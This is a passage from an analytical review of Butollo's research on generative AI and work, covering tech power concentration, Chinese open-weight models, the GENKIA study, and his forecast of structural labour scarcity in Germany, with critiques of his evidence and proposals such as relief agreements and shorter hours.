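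The concentration of power in technology companies is another. Providers decide how their models filter content and present the world's knowledge, most of it Western. Butollo describes the mass spread of generative AI, with its errors and biases, as a gigantic social experiment started by a private company, OpenAI. Within a few years, OpenAI moved from a non-profit orientation to a commercial one, amid internal power struggles in which democratic institutions had no say.

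The remaining harm is that profit and national rivalry steer AI development at the expense of the common good. Companies release ever larger models because their rivals do, and the energy this takes conflicts with the aim of a greener and fairer economy. This is the least developed part of the essay, because Butollo does not say which uses of AI would serve the common good or who should choose them. He also does not consider how far commercial competition might produce useful tools anyway.

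### Chinese models and falling prices

Butollo wrote shortly after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025. He considered R1 at least as capable as OpenAI's model and noted that it had needed much less computing power to train, but he judged that China still trailed the United States and that R1 changed little. He cited a Goldman Sachs article from 2023 as evidence of China's lag, though it was old for such a fast-moving field. He also attributed China's shortage of chips to the US Chips Act, although separate export controls limited the sales.

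His judgement has still held up. In December 2026 the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models are some months behind.

A lag of a few months matters less than the essay implies, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download the model, adapt it and run it without paying the developer. R1 was one of these models, but Butollo discussed only its efficiency. The open weights are the essay's main omission, because a provider can hardly charge a high rent for a model when a free one is nearly as good.

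Prices have also fallen. Developers have learned to get more out of the same computing power, and any company with enough computers can offer an open-weight model, so providers have to compete on price. Users who don't need the newest model, including those in poorer countries, can therefore get much more for their money than Butollo's argument suggests.

But even a free model runs on chips, which most companies rent from a cloud provider. Cheap and open models may therefore shift dependence from model developers to data centre owners and chip makers instead of ending it. Butollo pointed out that even DeepSeek had needed many powerful chips for training, and that investment in data centres was soaring. This part of his argument holds whichever company has the best model.

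Political dependence also remains. A European company that replaces an American model with a Chinese one gains a second source of supply, but both sources are abroad.

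## Generative AI and the argument that labour will be scarce

Butollo's main study of how people work with generative AI is the project "Generative KI in der Arbeitswelt" ("Generative AI in the World of Work"), or GENKIA. It ran from April 2024 to September 2026 at the WZB, the Weizenbaum Institute and the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), with funding from the federal labour ministry. Working on AI led Butollo to ask more broadly why there is more and more work after 150 years of automation. He answers this question in his 2026 book, where he predicts that Germany will run short of workers rather than jobs.

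### How people use generative AI at work

GENKIA's four main fields were journalism, programming, marketing and human resources. The researchers interviewed practitioners, studied German companies in depth and analysed users' posts in online forums. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Generative AI in the World of Work (GENKIA)* lists public administration as a fifth field. The team planned an experiment in local government offices to see how AI affects officials' productivity and the quality of their work.

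At the start of the project, Butollo, Gerber and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The Symbiosis of Generative AI and Work* that they expected useful results to depend on human skill and the introduction of AI to itself create work. Butollo presented findings that largely matched these expectations in a Hans Böckler Foundation podcast, *Wie profitieren Arbeitnehmer\*innen von KI?* (2025).

The team found some automation in every field, but augmentation, using technology to extend what workers do, was more common. In journalism, for instance, people still write most of the articles, but some large newspapers now let readers ask questions about the content in a chat.

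The team also found that employees need new skills. Butollo illustrated this with his own students, whom he required to write essays with AI. The stronger students wrote better essays, much as they would have without AI. The best essays took several rounds of instructions, checks and revisions.

Workloads can also rise, because employees have to learn the tools and check the results, and managers may demand far more output in less time. Georg von Richthofen, a member of the team, notes in HIIG's *Generative AI in the world of work* that ChatGPT can save research time but also require extra fact-checking.

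Butollo's clearest example comes from marketing. Agencies can now produce many things faster with AI, but their clients know this and expect more for their money. An agency that refuses may lose the client to a competitor, so all of them do more. The time saved goes into extra output, and staff may be as busy as before.

Swiss research has produced similar findings. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) reports in its press release *KI bei der Arbeit* (2026) that people who use generative AI every day mostly like it but feel growing pressure to deliver. The study is based on 30 interviews, according to ZHAW's *Ausgewählte Ergebnisse der qualitativen Studie*. Interviews like these and GENKIA's can show how extra work arises, but not whether it takes more hours than AI saves.

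### The argument of *Das knappe Gut Arbeit*

Butollo (2026) begins *Das knappe Gut Arbeit* with lorry drivers. A widely read study predicted that driverless lorries would soon replace them, yet Germany is short of about 80,000 drivers. He also cites an international study which found that employment had grown by 6 per cent in occupations that forecasts ten years earlier had rated at high risk of automation. Butollo thinks such forecasts fail because forecasters consider which work machines could take over but not where new work comes from.

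His own forecast rests on three premises:

1. Demand for labour holds up or grows, because new work offsets the labour that automation saves.
2. Germany's workforce will shrink by several million people as the population ages.
3. AI, deindustrialisation, immigration and longer working lives will not close the gap.

The result would be structural labour scarcity, a lasting shortage of workers that does not disappear when the economy slows.

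Butollo calls the new work a rebound effect of automation, whether it offsets the savings partly or wholly. He borrows the term from research on energy use. LED lamps, whose early industry he had studied in China, can cut the energy needed for lighting by up to 90 per cent, but people may then install more lamps and leave them on for longer. His slides for a lecture in March 2026, *Automation, labour shortages and social conflict*, list three such effects:

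- Production becomes more complex. Companies offer more varied products, replace them sooner, sell services along with them and coordinate longer supply chains.
- Automation needs workers of its own. People have to install and adapt the technology and look after the data. The German IT industry employs more than a million people and barely existed a few decades ago.
- Society needs more care for its members and more work to cut carbon emissions.

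Germany's environment agency counts extra consumption as a rebound effect only if the saving itself causes it. Butollo drops this condition and attributes the extra consumption to a capitalist economy, where companies seek higher sales and encourage people to consume more. This makes his concept very broad. For example, an ageing population needs more nurses whether or not factories buy robots, so care work can offset the labour that automation saves even though automation didn't create the need for it.

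The cause of the demand for labour hardly matters for a forecast of shortages. It matters more for the claim, in Suhrkamp's English summary of *The Scarcity of Labour / Das knappe Gut Arbeit*, that automation "actually produces more labour". The example of marketing agencies supports this claim, but that of nurses does not.

Economists often argue that rising wealth creates new work: automation frees money and labour, people develop new wants, and companies hire staff to satisfy them. Butollo accepts this as a description but objects that it makes the outcome look natural, when people could also use higher productivity to work less.

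### New work, saved work and shortages

Suppose the marketing agencies in a town require 1,000 hours of work a week, and AI saves 300 of them. Meanwhile, retirements reduce the hours that their staff can work from 1,000 to 850. Labour would then be scarce only if the agencies had more than 150 hours of new work a week.

| New work | Total work needed | Hours available | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
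| 400 hours | 1,100 | 850 | 250 hours short |
| 200 hours | 900 | 850 | 50 hours short |
| 50 hours | 750 | 850 | 100 hours too many |

Total work grows only if new work exceeds the 300 hours saved. With 200 hours of new work, total work falls by a tenth, but the agencies are still short of staff because the workforce has shrunk by more. Butollo makes the same point about Germany. Even if total employment declines in the coming decades, he expects the supply of workers to decline more. His forecast of scarce labour therefore does not depend on the bolder claim that automation increases total work.

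His evidence for that bolder claim is weaker than it looks. In the book he writes that employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has grown by about a quarter in recent decades, but in the Hans Böckler podcast he said that work had increased by 25 per cent since the 2010s. The shorter period is doubtful. A chart in his slides appears to show OECD employment from 2011 to 2022, in thousands of people, on a scale from 570,000 to 650,000. Even a rise across the whole scale would be only 14 per cent.

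Employment can also grow faster than total hours worked. If employment grows by 25 per cent while average hours fall by 8 per cent, total hours grow by only 15 per cent. Part-time work has become much more common in Germany, so the record number of jobs in 2024, which Butollo also cites, does not necessarily mean a record number of hours. His worldwide figure, 900 million more people in work since 2000, is an increase of about a third, roughly in line with population growth. These numbers are evidence against the old predictions that computers would cause mass unemployment, but they do not show that new work exceeded the labour saved.

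### A smaller workforce and a weak economy

The ageing of the workforce is the most reliable part of the forecast, because the people who will retire over the next 15 years are already in their fifties and sixties. Butollo points out that Germany's labour supply kept growing into the 2020s and is only now starting to shrink. Past shortages therefore had other causes, and he treats them as a foretaste of the shortages to come.

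Deindustrialisation reduces the demand for labour. According to Butollo, German industry has lost more than 10,000 jobs a month since early 2024. At 10,000 a month, it would lose 1.2 million in ten years. That is fewer than the several million workers he expects the labour market to lose, but it would close a considerable part of the gap if the people affected could move into vacant jobs. Butollo thinks retraining them is mostly unrealistic, so he expects layoffs and shortages at the same time.

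In *Weniger oder mehr*, Sell (2026) describes loud complaints about worker shortages in Germany at a time when unemployment is rising, even among skilled people, and young graduates receive one rejection after another. He also cites figures from the employer-linked German Economic Institute showing that job turnover, the number of jobs people start or leave relative to total employment, has fallen every year since 2022, to 30.1 per cent in 2025. Workers who expect to find something better usually change jobs more often, so the figures do not yet suggest that employees are in the stronger bargaining position. If scarcity is structural, it should persist through a slump like the current one, but so far it seems to do so only in some occupations.

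Butollo argues that Germany would need more than a million immigrants a year, but that Southern and Eastern Europe are short of workers themselves and governments are tightening immigration rules. If he means all arrivals, without subtracting people who leave, Germany has often exceeded this number. The harder task is persuading people to stay and getting them into suitable jobs. This part of the premise depends on political choices that could change.

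Longer working lives are also a political choice. Friedrich Merz started a debate on working more as soon as he became chancellor, and a higher retirement age is under discussion. Butollo sees a conflict between working more and private care work, which women mostly do. Many people already find combining a full-time job with a family too much, and would like to work less.

### AI, layoffs and productivity

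In the podcast, Butollo said that companies and the media blamed AI for job cuts that usually had other causes. When Amazon announced 14,000 cuts, many reports blamed AI, but the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, denied this. Butollo suspected that Amazon was saving on staff to pay for its investment in AI. The payment company Klarna had said that AI was replacing 700 jobs, but about a year later it admitted that it needed some people back. Christina Schildmann of the Hans Böckler Foundation added that Klarna's chief executive had said only that AI could not replace customer advisers *yet*.

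Later figures support Butollo on layoffs. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). This is a small number for three and a half years, and it includes any cuts that companies wrongly blamed on AI.

But companies can also replace people by not hiring them, which layoff counts miss. Butollo attributed the lack of entry-level jobs to the weak economy. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, cites payroll data in which early-career employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI. A weak economy does not easily explain why these jobs in particular were affected. Cuts at technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic might explain part of it, since programming is among the exposed jobs. Garicano calls the evidence mixed, but Butollo still dismissed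 the effect on beginners too quickly.

He also argued that AI had brought almost no productivity gains, and that productivity in the whole economy had been falling since digitalisation began. In fact, productivity in rich countries has generally continued to rise, but more slowly than before.

As further evidence, Butollo cited an MIT study in which, he said, only 5 per cent of pilot projects had saved a notable amount of labour. He almost certainly meant *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT's NANDA project. The study looked for a measurable effect on companies' profits rather than hours saved. Employees may finish a task in half the time without changing their company's profits, particularly if they use the rest of the day to produce more. Butollo had himself found people using AI at work without telling their employers, and a study of official projects would miss their gains.

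### AI agents that complete whole projects

The most serious challenge to Butollo's forecast is what AI systems have learned to do since he made it. In his March 2026 slides, he accepted that AI speeds up single tasks but argued that a job is more than the sum of its tasks. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects that clients had paid for, rather than single tasks, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

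In 2024 Butollo and colleagues thought that AI development would probably plateau at some point without major scientific breakthroughs. These results show no sign of a plateau. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), realistic tests of this kind, such as OpenAI's GDPval with its 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, have convinced some observers that AI will soon be able to do the full range of white-collar work.

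A freelance project is still easier to hand over to an AI agent than a job. The client has already decided what to order, whereas an employee often has to work out what the problem is, deal with colleagues and respond when plans change. The best agent fails at more than half of the projects, so someone has to check all of them.

Companies are also slow to use what AI can do. Even in programming, they use less than 40 per cent of the technical potential, according to an analysis of Anthropic's user data that economists cite in the German daily F.A.Z. (2026). But the share of German companies using AI in regular operations rose from 50 to 62 per cent within a year, according to a Weizenbaum Institute study reported in heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*. Slow adoption gives people time to adjust, but it is a weak basis for a forecast that covers decades.

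More capable agents could also weaken the rebound effects. When a marketing client asks for twice as many campaigns, the agency needs more staff only if people have to do the additional work. With earlier machines they usually did, because each machine did a narrow task. A knitting machine, for example, could not write advertisements for sweaters. An AI agent that can carry out many kinds of projects may do much of the new work as well, including the programming and data work that Butollo expects automation to create, so demand for marketing staff could fall even if demand for marketing doubled.

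However, the index covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer. Many of the shortages that concern Butollo are in nursing, transport and other work that people have to do in person, and software alone cannot fill them. The most likely outcome is therefore a shortage of nurses and electricians alongside too many applicants for some office jobs, rather than mass unemployment or general scarcity. Butollo's forecast remains plausible for much of the in-person work but has become doubtful for office work, which was GENKIA's subject.

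### Lower wages instead of fewer jobs

In *KI nimmt uns nicht die Jobs, sondern die Löhne* ("AI is taking our wages, not our jobs"), Nuno Teles (2026) agrees with Butollo that mass unemployment is not the immediate danger. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys in the short term, but he thinks employers will use it to devalue work and push down wages unless workers fight for public control of the technology.

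Butollo is more hopeful, because he expects labour scarcity to increase employees' market power. He adds that this power does not improve conditions by itself. Kraft (2026) notes in *Buch über Zukunft der Arbeit*, her review for the left-leaning newspaper taz, that he relies on strong unions.

The two views differ mainly over skills. A shortage raises the pay of experienced employees who are hard to replace, but if AI lets beginners produce acceptable work, employers have more people to choose from. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson likewise expect AI to change the value of expertise and not simply eliminate jobs. They consider it very hard to predict which occupations will gain.

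Butollo has some evidence against a general loss of skills. For *Generative AI and Changes to Knowledge Work* (2025), Butollo, Haase and colleagues interviewed experts and surveyed AI users in programming, science and coaching. They found that expertise did not lose importance and that working with AI made people more aware of what was essential to their profession. However, these are the perceptions of people who use AI, and people who have lost work to it may see things differently. Butollo and colleagues also report fears that "good-enough" automated products will become normal and hollow out professions. Customers may then stop paying for the expertise that professionals still have.

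Both effects can occur together, as in the Chinese knitwear factories, where wages rose even as new machines reduced the need for skill.

### Relief agreements, shorter hours and useful work

Butollo expects workloads to become a central issue in labour disputes, because staff in understaffed workplaces have to do the work of missing colleagues. His most practical proposal is the relief agreement (*Entlastungsvereinbarung*), in which an employer guarantees employee representatives a measurable reduction in workload. Employers often promise that new technology will make work easier. Butollo wants works councils to be sceptical of this promise and to approve the technology only if the employer puts the promise in writing.

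Butollo and colleagues had outlined the procedure in 2024. The two sides estimate how much time AI should save, decide how to monitor the savings and settle how employees will benefit. Schildmann points out that works councils have some leverage, since AI brings little benefit if employees do not cooperate.

Measuring relief will be difficult, though. Butollo and his colleagues found that works councils at two German companies could not properly analyse much simpler software. In the marketing example, AI may save exactly the time the agreement specifies, but the staff may still be overworked because clients order more. To protect them, an agreement would have to limit the total workload or guarantee enough staff, and an agency under pressure from competitors may refuse those terms.

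Butollo also wants unions to demand shorter working hours again, to reduce strain and to protect jobs that are at risk. One model is the T-ZUG, an annual payment in IG Metall's collective agreements that some employees can exchange for days off. He suggests a short full-time week for everyone as a long-term vision.

A shorter working week is hard to reconcile with his forecast that labour will be scarce. If everyone moved from 40 hours to 32, Germany would lose a fifth of its working time just as millions of people retired. Shorter hours might bring some workers back into exhausting jobs such as nursing and keep others from leaving, but they could hardly make up for the loss. The proposal is easier to justify where AI reduces the need for staff, because it would spread the remaining work over more people.

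Butollo proposes addressing the shortage by moving labour from work of doubtful social value to care, essential infrastructure and the ecological transformation. In his slides, he calls for fewer "bullshit jobs" and for public investment programmes with social goals. He acknowledges that this challenges employers' power to decide what people work on, a power he regards as fundamental to capitalism. The proposal also raises the question of who would judge which jobs are useful.

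His doubts about retraining imply a limit on how fast such a change could happen. If most car workers cannot become nurses, the care sector will have to recruit mainly young people entering the workforce, and it would need to offer better pay and conditions to attract them.
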